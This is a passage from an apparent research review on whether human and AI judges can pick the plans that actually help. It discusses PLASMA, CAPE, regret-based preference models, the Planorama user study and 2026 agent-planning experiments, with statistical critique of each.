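Earlier studies of written plans also asked about named qualities instead of an overall choice. Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (*PLASMA*, 2023) trained small language models to write plans for everyday goals such as seeing a movie. To clean their training data, they collected 13,000 human labels that marked samples as valid or invalid. A plan was invalid if it was off-topic, incomplete or had its steps in an illogical order. To compare the finished systems, they had crowd workers rate plans for 250 goals from 1 to 5 on order, coverage of the necessary steps, and overall quality.

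The average ratings for coverage and overall quality were almost identical. For each of the 16 model set-ups, and for the human-written plans, the two averages were within 0.07 points of each other. Ratings for order were mostly higher than overall ratings, by as much as 0.52 points.

The averages are consistent with the idea that completeness drives people's overall opinion of a plan, but they can't establish it. Sources with better coverage also had better order, so a worker who cared only about order would have ranked the sources in much the same way. Workers who rate several qualities of the same plan may also let one rating influence the next. Comparing plans with the same order but different coverage would be more informative, but averages for whole systems don't allow that comparison.

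The workers gave human-written plans an average of 4.56 for coverage and 4.57 overall, while plans from the largest GPT-3 model, prompted with five examples, averaged 4.88 and 4.90. The model's plans may have left out fewer necessary steps, or they may only have spelled out steps that any person would take for granted. The workers judged the plans by reading them, so their ratings don't show which explanation is right.

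Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *CAPE*, asked a narrower question. Their system uses a language model to plan household tasks and prompts it for a correction when an action turns out to be impossible. Five annotators read each plan and said whether it would accomplish the task. A yes-or-no question about one quality leaves annotators little room to trade completeness against neatness, but it does not distinguish a plan that misses one small step from a plan that achieves nothing.

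In the study, a household simulator checked whether each action was possible, while annotators judged whether the plans were correct. The two results differed greatly. SayCan, an earlier planning method, chooses each step from those the robot can currently perform. When it was given perfect information about which steps those were, all of its plans were executable, but annotators judged only 29% of them correct. The best version of CAPE produced slightly fewer executable plans (96%) but far more correct ones (50%). Brahman and colleagues found a smaller gap between executability and correctness among human-written plans in the same simulator. All were executable, but human judges accepted only two thirds as correct.

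The annotators disagreed even on this simple question. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two judges, ranged from 0.33 to 0.51 across the methods tested in the simulator. That is low enough to suggest that people have different standards for what a household task requires. Using five annotators per plan averages out some of those differences but doesn't give the annotators a shared standard.

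### Feasibility

Raman and colleagues showed annotators each plan only up to the point where it stopped being executable in the simulator, so the annotators didn't have to spot impossible actions. This was sensible, because whether an action is possible often depends on facts that aren't in the plan.

The simulated agent, for example, can't pick something up unless it has a free hand, but the step "Pick up the cup" doesn't show whether its hands are empty or full. The researchers also tested their system on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, which had to stand up before it could walk. A plan that takes two hands may be fine for a person and impossible for this robot. If the same written plan works in one kitchen and fails in another, even a careful judge who sees only the text has to give the same verdict on both, and one verdict will be wrong.

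A careful reader can detect some impossible steps from the text. In the block puzzle described earlier, the problem statement places C on top of A, so the arm can't pick up A first. Background knowledge helps too, but it gives only an estimate, such as how often a ticket like the one in Plan A is refundable. That estimate may lead to the better choice in many pairs of plans and still be wrong about the pair at hand.

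People may also neglect feasibility when they could assess it. The psychologists Liberman and Trope reported in 1998 that people give more weight to how desirable an outcome is, relative to how feasible the action is, when the action is in the distant future. Someone reading a plan that another person or a machine will carry out may feel a similar distance from it, which would fit the complaint by Valmeekam and colleagues that readers give impossible everyday plans the benefit of the doubt. This is a conjecture, because delaying an action differs from having someone or something else carry it out, and the effect needs to be replicated with people who are judging plans.

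A direct test would show judges pairs of plans that match in length, wording and coverage, except that one plan contains an impossible step. Judges would know the fact that makes the step impossible in one version of the test but not in the other. If they reliably chose the workable plan only when they knew the fact, the problem would be missing information. If they often chose the impossible plan in both versions, the problem would be inattention, and giving them more facts wouldn't help much.

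### Plausibility

A reader who hasn't tried a plan has to rely partly on whether it looks like the kind of plan that works. Robotics researchers have a related concept called explicability. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), it depends on whether people can connect a robot's actions to recognisable tasks. Each action gets a label for every task it seems to serve, so it can have several labels or none. A formula suited to the setting then converts the labels into a score from 0 to 1. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses a simpler definition, in which behaviour is explicable if it matches a plan the human expects.

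Explicability differs slightly from plausibility, because a reader can find a plan surprising and still think it will work. But the two often go together. Many people would expect to change a flight by cancelling the ticket, collecting the refund and buying another, so nothing in Plan A looks out of place. Other surface features, such as brevity and words shared with the question, can affect choices without making a plan more likely to work.

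Predictability is a stricter requirement than explicability. A robot's behaviour is predictable if a person who has seen the beginning can guess the rest. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define the predictability of a plan after *t* actions as

$$\mathcal{P}_t = P(a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_T \mid S, G, a_1, \ldots, a_t)$$

This is the probability that an observer who knows the starting state *S* and the goal *G*, and has seen the first *t* actions, correctly infers all the remaining actions. The formula assumes that observers expect efficient plans more than inefficient ones, so an action sequence is easy to guess if every alternative is clearly less efficient.

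The researchers applied this to a robot that had to visit several targets. The shortest route sometimes starts with a move that leaves the order of the later targets unclear. Their planner accepted a longer route if its first move made the rest obvious. Comparing the two routes is useful because the longer one gives up some efficiency to be more predictable.

In the first of two experiments, 200 people watched robots online. Some guessed a robot's route before it moved, others after one move, and others after two. The robots used three planners: one that chose the shortest route, one designed to be predictable after one move, and one designed to be predictable after two. People who guessed before seeing a move preferred the shortest-route robot and often called it efficient or logical. People who had seen one move preferred the robot designed to be predictable after one move. One person who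 had seen at least one move compared the shortest-route robot to "a dysfunctional computer". The shortest-route robot used the same planner throughout, so the difference in opinion came from what people had seen and what they needed to do with it.

The group that saw two moves guessed at least as well with the robot designed for two moves as with the one designed for one, but they didn't prefer it. Many found its opening moves confusing or frustrating. The strange-looking start seems to have made people like the robot less, even though it didn't make their task harder. This is some evidence that plausibility affects people's choices separately from how useful the behaviour is to them.

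The second experiment tested 14 people in person. An autonomous robot visited five targets, and participants had to steer a small remote-controlled robot to the third, fourth and fifth before the autonomous one arrived. They tried this four times with a robot that took the shortest route and four times with a predictable one. They completed significantly more rounds with the predictable robot, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with it.

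Most participants preferred the more predictable robot, even though its routes were less efficient. But they chose after working with both robots, and may have preferred that one because they had succeeded more often with it. Someone who picks a plan on sight has no such experience. Predictability also had a practical benefit here, because participants had to anticipate the robot's next move. There is no such benefit when an agent rebooks a flight overnight, although a plan that follows a familiar pattern may still appeal to the person approving it.

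### Good decisions and good luck

Judges who compare completed trajectories also choose, often without noticing, whether to judge what happened or how well the agent decided given what it could have known. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes both approaches with the Bradley–Terry formula, using a different *u* for each. Both versions assign every step of a trajectory a reward, a number that measures how good that step is for the judge.

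Under the summed-reward model, which most earlier work on learning from preferences assumes, people compare the totals:

$$u = R = \sum_t r_t$$

Under the regret model, they compare how far each trajectory fell short of the best available decisions:

$$u = -G, \qquad G = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

Here *V*\* is the total reward an agent can expect from its current state if it makes the best decisions from then on. *Q*\* is the total reward it can expect if it first takes the action it actually took and then makes the best decisions. *V*\* minus *Q*\* is zero when the action was the best one available, and positive otherwise. Luck doesn't affect the difference, because both are expected values from before the action's result was known.

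Knox and colleagues give an example with one decision. A safe action always earns 0. A risky action has an even chance of earning 11 or losing 10, so it earns 0.5 on average and is the slightly better decision.

| What happened | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The agent played safe | 0 | 0.5 |
| The agent took the risk and won | 11 | 0 |
| The agent took the risk and lost | −10 | 0 |

When a judge compares the agent that took the risk and lost with the one that played safe, the summed-reward model implies that the judge chooses the unlucky agent about once in 22,000 comparisons. Under the regret model, that rises to 62% of the time, because the unlucky agent made the slightly better decision.

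If the prize falls from 11 to 9, the risk is no longer worth taking, but winning is still better than playing safe, and playing safe is still better than losing. A judge who always picks the higher total will therefore make the same choices in both situations. A developer can't learn from these choices whether the agent should take the risk, no matter how many they collect.

The same thing happens in the flight example when the agent is lucky. If nine in ten tickets are refundable, most completed runs give a judge good reason to choose Plan A, even though Plan B was the better decision before anyone knew whether the ticket was refundable. A judge who looks at completed runs will see the fault in Plan A only one time in ten.

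To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a simple game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks had small costs or benefits. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 50 participants and 1,812 preferences between short stretches of driving. They scored each model by its average prediction loss, where lower is better and an uninformed guess gets 0.69. The summed-reward model got 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The difference is real but not large, roughly that between giving people's actual choices a probability of 54% and 57%.

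The game also had no element of chance, so these choices can't show whether people forgive bad luck. Without chance, the regret of a stretch of driving depends on how good the starting position was, what the van earned on the way, and how good its final position was. The summed-reward model counts only the earnings. The result therefore shows that people care where a trajectory leads. In one of the researchers' illustrations, most people would rather be in a car that has just avoided a crash, even if it has a scrape, than in an undamaged car speeding towards a wall.

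A follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the wording of the question changes what people compare. Three groups of nine people compared the same pairs of paths. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes moved choices significantly towards the summed-reward model. Asking about decision-making moved them slightly towards the regret model, but with so few people the change could easily be chance.

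Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could end badly. They gave each wording of the question to ten people. Asking about decision-making again produced no significant shift towards regret. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did, although the researchers had designed that question to make people think about where the van ended up. Wording evidently affects people's choices, but the effect is hard to predict.

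Training had a stronger effect. People taught to calculate either summed reward or regret used that measure significantly more than an untrained group did, with ten people in each group. When the researchers taught the method in one game and tested people in another, only the summed-reward training carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Yet the untrained group in the new game already fitted the regret model better than the trained group fitted the summed-reward model, so people may judge by regret fairly naturally when nobody asks them to calculate it.

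## Whether people choose the plans that help them

A preference for short or familiar plans would do no harm if those plans worked better. To find out whether it misleads people, researchers have to record which plan people choose, then measure how well people do with both that plan and the one they rejected. Balepur and colleagues did this on a website called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 questions using 600 plans, two for each question. The users compared plans 5,584 times and carried out plans 4,388 times.

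### Choosing one plan and getting another

Half the questions were maths word problems and half were trivia questions that required several linked facts, such as how many stars are on the flag of the country where a singer's spouse is a citizen. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan. Many of these were ambiguous or had wrong recorded answers, so the researchers checked and corrected the whole set twice.

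For each question, one of four language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 72B or Llama 3 405B) wrote both plans. The model was told to use two different approaches, make both plans as fast as possible to follow, and not give away the answer or any intermediate result. The plans averaged about three steps.

Users saw a question with its two plans and said which would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called a tie. The website then gave them one of the two plans at random. They saw its steps one at a time and had three minutes to answer, using a calculator for maths or a search tool for trivia. They could keep trying until time ran out, but the researchers counted only the first attempt when measuring accuracy.

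Without the random draw, the results would have mixed up the quality of a plan with the kind of person who picks it. Suppose confident users like terse plans and are also good at maths. If everyone had used the plan they chose, terse plans would have looked helpful because their users were good at maths. The draw also produced results for plans that hardly anyone wanted. People could still have tried harder when they got the plan they had picked, but that would only have made the preferred plans look better than they were.

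A third of the users went straight to a plan without making any comparisons, but could switch to the other one. The researchers dropped the runs in which anyone switched. In the remaining runs, these users were about as fast and accurate as everyone else, so comparing plans seems not to have affected speed or accuracy.

### Separating the plan from the person

Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would know the answer by the second attempt. Different people therefore used each plan, and one plan may have had the luck of better problem-solvers. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test item from the same set of answers. Here an item is a question together with one of its plans. The probability that user *j* answers item *i* correctly is

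$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

where θ is the user's skill, β is the item's difficulty, and γ is how sharply success on that item depends on skill. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, with a person matched against a task instead of one plan against another.

To see what the correction does, suppose γ is 1, Plan X has a difficulty of 0.5 and went to users with a skill of 1, and Plan Y has a difficulty of 0 and went to users with a skill of 0. About 62% of the first group and 50% of the second will succeed, so Plan X has the higher raw success rate. But the first group also does better than the second on other questions. The model uses those other answers to estimate each user's skill, and can then correctly estimate that Plan Y is easier to use.

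Speed enters through a second equation. For correct answers only, the expected logarithm of the time taken is

$$\mu + \gamma'_i(\beta'_i - \theta_j)$$

so time rises with difficulty and falls with skill. The researchers left out the time spent on wrong answers because a slow failure might mean that a plan was confusing or that it kept the user motivated. The difficulties in the two equations, β and β′, are rescaled versions of a single number, and an item scores as difficult if people are slow on it, make errors on it, or both. The two plans for a question share whatever difficulty the question itself has. Any remaining difference belongs to the plans, and the plan with the lower score counts as the more helpful.

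The findings don't seem to depend on how helpfulness is defined. Balepur and colleagues reached the same conclusions whether they defined the more helpful plan by accuracy alone, by time alone, or by accuracy with time as a tie-break.

### How often the preferred plan was the better one

The researchers then tested four ways of predicting which plan in a pair would help users more. The first was the users' own majority choice. The second was GPT-4o's choice when asked nearly the same question as the users. The third was to have a GPT-4o agent carry out both plans with similar tools and compare how well it did with each. The fourth was the scores of six reward models that ranked highly on a standard benchmark in 2024. A tie counted as half a correct answer.

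| Predictor of the plan that helped users more | Maths (150 pairs) | Trivia (150 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority choice | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

Most of these figures fall within the 42% to 58% that guessing usually produces on 150 pairs. Over all 300 questions, the users' majority picked the more helpful plan 152 times and the less helpful one 129 times, with 19 ties. That gives 53.8%, with a margin of error of nearly six points. With the two sets combined, GPT-4o as a judge averaged 57.5% and the agent's results averaged 60.0%, both better than chance.

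GPT-4o did slightly better than the users, by ten pairs in maths and one in trivia, and ten pairs out of 150 could easily be luck. The lead therefore hardly needs the explanation Balepur and colleagues suggest, which is that an outsider who won't be doing the task may be less biased.

The random draw gave users the plan they had wanted about half the time, and they were about as fast and accurate with it as with the other plan. Personal fit therefore doesn't explain the weak results, and a system that learned each user's taste in plans would not have helped these users much. The majority vote alone might have hidden good individual judgement. If one user thinks best in totals and another in averages, each could pick the right plan for themselves while the majority choice helps neither.

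Another advantage of that comparison is that it pools many hundreds of runs and doesn't require anyone to decide which plan in each pair was better. If the users who made comparisons contributed two-thirds of the runs, it measures the gap in accuracy to within about four percentage points for each kind of question. But even fairly good judges would produce a gap of only about that size if the plans were similar. Suppose the two plans in a typical pair differ by ten points in success rate, and users spot the better one 70% of the time. Users who get their choice then have the better plan in 70% of cases, against 30% for users who get the other, so the groups' success rates differ by only four points. The result is therefore good evidence that choosing between these plans helped little, but weaker evidence that people can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

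All six reward models did worse than chance at identifying which plan would help the GPT-4o agent, with accuracies from 38.7% to 43.3% in maths and from 34.7% to 42.7% in trivia. Always giving the agent the plan with the lower score would have worked better than giving it the one with the higher score. These twelve results are weaker evidence against the models than twelve independent results would be, because the models agreed with one another on 73% to 91% of pairs and probably learned from similar data. They were better at predicting what users would choose, with accuracies from 53% to 67%, as one would expect of models trained on preferences.

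### What the choices followed

To see what explained the choices, the researchers measured five surface features of each plan: the number of steps, the average number of words per step, its overlap in wording with the question, the variety of its vocabulary, and a standard readability score. They used the differences in these features between the two plans in each pair to predict which plan people chose, which plan the models chose, and which plan helped. The table gives adjusted R², the share of the variation explained, reduced to account for the number of features. It can fall slightly below zero.

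| What the five features predict | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' choices | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Choices of GPT-4o and the reward models | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Which plan helped users | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Which plan helped the agent | 0.00 | 0.03 |

In trivia, five surface features that don't capture what a plan tells the reader to do account for more than half of the variation in the models' choices, but about an eighth of the variation in users' choices. Balepur and colleagues call the link between surface features and preferences strong, which is fair for the models but overstates it for the users, whose choices depended mostly on things these features don't measure.

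Noise also explains some of the contrast in the table. A reward model gives the same plan the same score every time, so its choices are easy to predict if they follow any pattern. Estimates of helpfulness come from a handful of runs by different people, so some of their variation is random and no set of features could predict it.

Users preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step in both trivia and maths. In trivia, the models preferred plans with more steps, but short ones. In maths, they showed no clear preference about the number of steps. Users favoured plans that repeated words from the question when the question was trivia, and models favoured them in both subjects. In maths, both users and models favoured plans with a repetitive vocabulary, perhaps because a list of steps that all begin "calculate" looks orderly.

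In trivia, plans with fewer steps did help both users and the agent more, so users were right to prefer short plans there, whereas the reward models preferred long ones. This may partly explain why the reward models predicted the agent's trivia results so badly. It can't explain the results in maths, where the number of steps had no bearing on how the agent did. The evidence that short plans help is only moderate (*p* = 0.02 for both users and the agent), and the researchers tested 20 such links between a feature and helpfulness, so one would be expected to reach significance at the 0.05 level by chance.

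### Where the choices went wrong

Balepur and colleagues read all 129 pairs in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. In one pair, the plans were for answering a trivia question about which country originated the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. Users preferred the plan that looked for the sport's country of origin in a single search. When one user tried this, the search tool returned an unhelpful page about the Super Smash, a cricket competition. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the right answer.

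Neither plan shows how the search tool will respond to a long query. The single search is shorter, and with a better tool it might have been the better plan. Users were in the same position as a reader of Plan A in the flight example who doesn't know the fare rule. Someone who had used that search tool a lot might have chosen differently.

In another pair, for a question about the director Andrew Stanton, the plans were almost identical, but one had users find his "major films" and the other his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second plan, but only 67% of those who followed it succeeded, while everyone who followed the first did. Five users typed the second plan's phrase into the search tool and landed on the page for *John Carter*, a well-known box office failure. Here too the fault came from how the tool matched words, which few readers would have foreseen.

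A basketball problem shows a different kind of error. A player scores 345 points in 15 games. She makes four free throws (one point each) and five two-point shots per game, and the question is how many three-point shots she averages per game. The plan that most users preferred works with season totals. It subtracts 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-point shots, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-point shots. Dividing 45 by 15 games gives 3. The other plan first divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game. Subtracting 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-point shots leaves 9 points, or 3 three-point shots.

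Both plans are correct, and neither needs facts that users lack. Yet only 30% of the users who worked with totals got the right answer, compared with 100% of those who worked per game. The researchers think users chose the totals plan because it follows a rule many people learn at school, to add things up before dividing. Users could have noticed that the per-game plan keeps every number small after its first step and has fewer quantities to track. But noticing this takes some imagination about what can go wrong, and users comparing the plans may ask only whether each one leads to the answer.

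In one pair of plans for a maths problem, every user chose the plan that led to a wrong answer. That plan was neatly structured, while the correct one ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. Users could have found the error by working through the plan, so they missed it through inattention, not for lack of information.

Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts, by users and by the agent, to follow some of the least helpful plans. Most failed because the user or agent carried out a correct step badly, not because of wrong plans of this kind. One plan told users to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price of a bracelet, and a user multiplied by six instead of seven. The researchers conclude that a plan can be correct without being helpful, and that developers should also want plans that are simple and clear enough to prevent slips.

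It isn't always easy to tell whether a plan's step was wrong or the user carried it out badly. The researchers give the example of a user who submitted 81.78 when the correct answer was 82, and they attribute the mistake to the user's failure to round. The number matches one plan's result for a question about the average percentage of popcorn kernels that pop in three bags. That plan pools the kernels from all the bags, which gives 81.78%. The other plan averages the three percentages, as the question asks, and gives exactly 82%. If the user's number came from the first plan, the plan used the wrong method, and rounding would only have hidden the error.

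The Jessica example raises a more serious problem. If people mostly fail because they miscount letters or mistype a number, many failures will have little to do with the plan they were using. These slips would even out across enough users, but when there are only a few, they can determine which of two plans looks more helpful.

### How far to trust the "more helpful" label

Users carried out each plan about seven times on average, going by the study's totals, or eight to nine times according to a table in its appendix. Suppose one plan leads to success 80% of the time and another 60%, a large difference for two plans that have both passed a quality check. After seven runs of each, the better plan will have the better record only about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. If the true rates are 85% and 80%, this falls to 59%.

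A judge can't look more accurate than the label they are compared with. If a judge picks the truly better plan with probability *q*, and the label is right with probability *r*, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = qr + (1 - q)(1 - r)$$

Reversing this calculation gives the true accuracy that would produce the measured figures, provided that errors in the label are unrelated to the judge's choices.

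| If the label is right in | Users' majority | GPT-4o as a judge | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| 80% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| 70% | 60% | 69% | 75% |
| 60% | 69% | 88% | 100% |

If the label is fairly reliable, users are poor judges of plans. But if it is right only 60% of the time, the same data would fit users who are right more than two-thirds of the time and a GPT-4o judge that is rarely wrong. The label is probably right more often than that, because it also takes time into account, which the calculation for seven runs leaves out. The agent's 62.7% in trivia also suggests that at least the trivia labels contain a real signal. However, the published figures don't show which row of the table applies.

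Some checks on the label are less reassuring than they look. Balepur and colleagues fitted their model five times and got the same result each time for which plan was better in every pair. This shows that the fitting procedure is stable, but all five fits used the same runs, so they would also match on a difference that was pure luck. Switching to plain accuracy or plain time has the same weakness.

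The researchers also sorted the plans in each pair into a better and a worse one by their average results, and found clear differences in accuracy and time between the groups. But sorting by results would create some difference even if the plans in each pair were equally good. Two plans that both work 80% of the time will differ by about 16 points on average after seven runs each, and whichever was ahead by chance would go into the better group.

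A more informative check would be to split the users into two halves, work out the more helpful plan from each half separately, and see how often the two answers match. If they matched for nearly every pair of plans, unreliable labels would be unlikely to explain why users did so poorly at choosing the more helpful plan. Balepur and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could try this without recruiting anyone. Recruiting more people to get reliable labels would be much more expensive. The original study cost $4,000, and to identify the better plan 95% of the time, a study would need about 27 runs of each plan if their success rates were 80% and 60%, and more than 300 if they were 85% and 80%.

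The design also made the task harder for judges than it might be elsewhere. Every plan came from a capable model told to be brief and fast, and the researchers checked the plans by hand. Comparing two decent three-step plans for a school maths problem is different from spotting a plan that will cancel a non-refundable ticket. The study doesn't show how well people would do if one plan in each pair were badly flawed, although the pair in which every user picked the wrong maths plan isn't encouraging.

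The results for model judges are more out of date than the results for people. GPT-4o and the six reward models date from 2024, and stronger models might work through each plan before judging it, which would expose errors like the one in that maths plan. They still couldn't determine how an unfamiliar search tool would respond without trying it.

### Related evidence from 2026

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with new plans and more runs, but several studies from 2026 relate to parts of it. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an AI agent for spreadsheets. One asked questions and wrote a plan that users could edit before it started work, and the other started immediately. The 24 participants used both and rated the planning version higher as a collaborator and as a support for creative work, but the finished workbooks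 were not notably different.

The participants may have had good reasons for preferring the planning version. They spent less effort on corrections with it, and the quality of a finished workbook doesn't reflect that effort. With 24 people, the study could also have missed a modest improvement in quality. It compared having a plan with not having one, so it can't show whether people recognise the better of two plans. Still, even after completing real tasks with both versions, the participants gave opinions that were a poor guide to the quality of the result.

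People can also prefer less effective help even when they know how well they did with it. In an online fact-checking study, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026, *It Matters How You Say It*) gave 98 people advice in eight styles as they decided whether claims were true. After each claim, participants learned whether they had been right. Accuracy rose most when the advice explained the reasoning step by step or simply stated the key facts, but participants most liked the style that offered plausible, tangential context. Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory, and its results are tentative because each style came with a different set of five claims, and some sets may have been easier to improve on than others.

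Both studies cast doubt on the idea that developers can fix preference judgements by asking people after they have used a plan instead of before. People who have used a plan know facts they lacked when they first read it, but they may still care about things other than accuracy, and they may not work out which kind of help produced their successes.

Preferences also change over time. In *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by the same first author, 19 computer scientists chose which steps a research agent should take when writing a report for them, such as adding a section on datasets. Five months later, 18 of them chose again for four of their earlier questions. The new choices matched the old ones with an average F1 score of 0.67, where a perfect match gets 1 and guessing gets about 0.5. Individual scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.95.

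Many of the changes made sense. For example, one participant had asked for a definition of fall detection to suit an intended audience, and later rejected it because they already knew what a fall was. The better plan for a person can therefore change from month to month, which limits how well any fixed label can match their choices. This matters less in Planorama, because the answer to a maths problem doesn't change. The participants in the follow-up judged whether the agent had carried out the steps they chose. The researchers warn that systems built around such choices may feel helpful without improving what people achieve.

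People also preferred short plans in a setting with more at stake. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 choices between two plans for repairing damage an agent had caused, for instance by installing a malicious update. People favoured fast, narrowly targeted plans, even at the expense of thoroughness and preventing a recurrence. When two people judged the same pair, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.15). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that recovery involves trade-offs with no single right answer. It could equally mean that people found it hard to tell from a description which plan would work. Nobody carried out the plans in these pairs, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

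Balepur and colleagues conclude that developers should train models on what happens when people use a plan, and not only on which plan people like. They would still give preferences some role, because a system that optimises only for results could become paternalistic. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) reports a first test of something similar in web design, in which two language models were trained to build web interfaces using feedback from several sources. Feedback from operating an interface seemed to improve the models' later work more than feedback from reading its code. A web page is easy to try out many times at no risk, but many of the plans that developers most want judged in advance are for tasks where a trial run is expensive or can't be undone.

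## Whether highly rated agent plans succeed more often

It is easier to compare a judge's scores with the plans' results when agents carry out the plans than when people do. People make slips and can attempt a question only once before they know the answer, whereas an agent can start the same task afresh as often as a developer will pay for.

### Scores before execution and success after it

Oota and colleagues, who found that agents often depart from the plans they declare, also had an LLM judge rate the plans. The judge saw the goal, the available tools and the written plan, but not its execution. It scored each plan as a whole number from 0 to 3 for whether it covered the goal, chose suitable tools, put its steps in a sensible order and avoided waste. Agents attempted 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, such as heating a tomato and putting it in the bin.

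Each model had to plan in four modes. A predefined plan stays fixed during execution. With a sequential plan, the executor can revise the rest of the plan after each step. A hierarchical plan splits the task into subgoals for separate workers. In search mode, the model writes several plans, the executor tries each from a fresh start, and a second judge picks the most promising trajectory. In a fifth condition, the model chose its own mode and a generic executor received the plan as advice.

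| Planning mode | DeepSeek-V4: plan score | DeepSeek-V4: success | Qwen3.6: plan score | Qwen3.6: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
| Sequential | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Search | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |
| Own choice, generic executor | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |

For DeepSeek-V4, the two kinds of plan with the lowest scores succeeded most often. The pattern was less consistent for Qwen3.6, but search again had the lowest score and the highest success rate. Choosing a planning mode by its average score would have led to poor results with DeepSeek-V4 and missed the best option with Qwen3.6.

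Each row of the table has a different executor, so this doesn't show that the judge rated the plans wrongly. When DeepSeek-V4 chose its own mode, it chose sequential plans for about four tasks in five. Its plans in that condition had an average rating of 2.84, the same as when it had to plan sequentially, but the success rate was 16 points lower. The judge couldn't have predicted the lower success rate from the plans, because it had no information about which executor would receive them.

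Search also had more chances to succeed, since it tried an average of 3.3 candidate plans per task with DeepSeek-V4. To test the effect of extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran an agent without a plan three times on each task and had the same kind of judge pick the best run. This method succeeded on 53% of tasks, compared with 92% for search over the same number of repeats of the experiment, so extra attempts can't explain the whole gap. They might explain search's lead over hierarchical planning, though. At least one of three hierarchical runs succeeded on 96% of tasks, so a judge that always picked a successful run when there was one would also reach 96%.

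The scoring criteria may also have counted against search plans. One search plan in the study includes steps to follow if the tomato is in the fridge and others if it is on the countertop. At least one set of steps will be unnecessary, and the judge's instructions treat unnecessary steps as a fault. But an agent that doesn't know where the tomato is has good reason to prepare for both.

### Comparing plans within one mode

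Comparing plans within a single mode removes most of these complications. Oota and colleagues calculated the correlation between plan score and success across the 134 tasks, separately for each mode, model and repeat. All 20 correlations were between −0.181 and 0.181, and 11 were negative. If scores were unrelated to success, about 95% of correlations from samples of 134 tasks would fall between −0.17 and 0.17, so about one of the 20 would be expected to fall outside that range by chance.

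These results are too limited to show that plan scores in general are worthless. The judge was Gemma-4-26B, a fairly small model, and the correlations come from one benchmark. The scores were also bunched near the top of the scale. DeepSeek-V4's sequential plans averaged 2.84 out of 3, so if the scores were whole numbers, at most 16% of the plans, or about 21, scored below 3. The correlation for these plans therefore depended on how that small group differed from the rest.

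The judge also scored only one plan per task in each mode and repeat, so the correlations compare plans for different tasks. In ALFWorld, an expert takes about four steps to examine an object under a lamp and about nine to find and place two objects. An excellent plan for a nine-step task may fail more often than a mediocre plan for a four-step task. Developers usually want to know which of two plans for the same task is better, and a judge could be good at picking the better one even if its scores had almost no correlation with success across tasks.

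Another possible explanation is that agents didn't follow the plans. The generic executor departed from the plan in most runs on three of the four benchmarks, including ALFWorld, but it's often debatable whether an agent followed a plan. Two people who checked 100 trajectories agreed on only 71% of them (a kappa of 0.35), and the rule-based checker agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

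Departures from the plan were not the main reason scores failed to predict success, because scores also failed to predict it in predefined mode, where the executor couldn't revise the plan. DeepSeek-V4 completed 87% of the steps in its predefined plans, yet the correlations between score and success there were −0.03 and −0.01. If the judge could tell better plans from worse ones, something else must have hidden that skill.

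### A plan can change what an agent does without changing the result

Even when an agent pays close attention to a plan, the details a judge cares about may have little effect on success. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) selected 160 tasks in which an agent had two useful things to look up and could start with either. The tasks came from simulated retail and airline customer service and from AgentDojo, a set of tasks involving travel, banking, messaging and office work. For each task, they wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which item to look up first. One pair differed by a single word, which told the agent to start with either the ratings or the prices of some Paris hotels.

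Switching the priority stated in the plan changed the probability that an agent looked up a given item first by 60 to 99 percentage points, depending on the item, the model and the kind of task. Comparing only runs with and without a plan would have hidden this effect. On the retail tasks, one model looked up one item first in 91% of runs when the plan told it to, in 85% without a plan, and in less than 1% when the plan prioritised the other item. A developer who saw only the first two figures might think the model was ignoring its plan, when the plan mostly told it to do what it would have done anyway.

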